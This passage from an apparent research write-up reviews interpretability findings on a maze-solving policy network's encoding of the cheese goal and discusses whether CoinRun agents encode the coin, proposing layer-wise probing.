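The best evidence that a network both encodes the goal object and uses that encoding comes from the cheese maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

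About halfway through the network, the activity of 11 of 128 channels followed the position of the cheese. In a test of whether the mouse used these channels, their activations in 200 mazes were replaced with activations from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely action where the routes to the cheese and the corner split in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the mouse's choice mainly through the position of the cheese.

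Mini and colleagues also redirected the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a high value. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that the network had other ways of tracking the cheese.

Inspection alone could have led to a different conclusion. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inspected an early part of a maze network from the same project and found no channel that responded only to the cheese. They suggested that the network might ignore the cheese because of goal misgeneralization, or detect it only in deeper layers. The 11 channels make the second explanation more likely.

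Information about the cheese may also fade from later layers. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes many channels in the last convolutional layer that point up, down, left or right. Following them leads to the cheese when it is in the top-right region, but they often still point to the top right when it is elsewhere. If CoinRun agents work similarly, most of the information about the coin may already be gone by the penultimate layer, which Trinh and colleagues' trigger read.

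The maze result may not carry over to the coin, though. The cheese moved around within its region during training, so the mouse had to locate it to finish the maze efficiently, whereas the CoinRun agent never had to locate the coin separately from the end of the level. Brown and Young found that an agent's existing preferences for some features of a goal can inhibit it from learning to value others. They relate this to gradient starvation, in which dominant features suppress the learning of weaker ones. Going right could suppress learning about the coin in the same way. But Brown and Young measured only which objects agents chose, so their result could explain why an agent doesn't use the coin, but it doesn't show that the agent's network fails to encode it.

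The standard agent's middle layers probably encode the coin, at least when the coin is in its usual surroundings, and the penultimate layer probably encodes it weakly. ACE's result also suggests that the network already had some usable information about the coin, since the short further training left little time to learn coin detection from scratch. Probing every layer of a standard agent would test this without new reinforcement learning. If a middle layer encodes the coin clearly, the next trigger to try is one that reads that layer.
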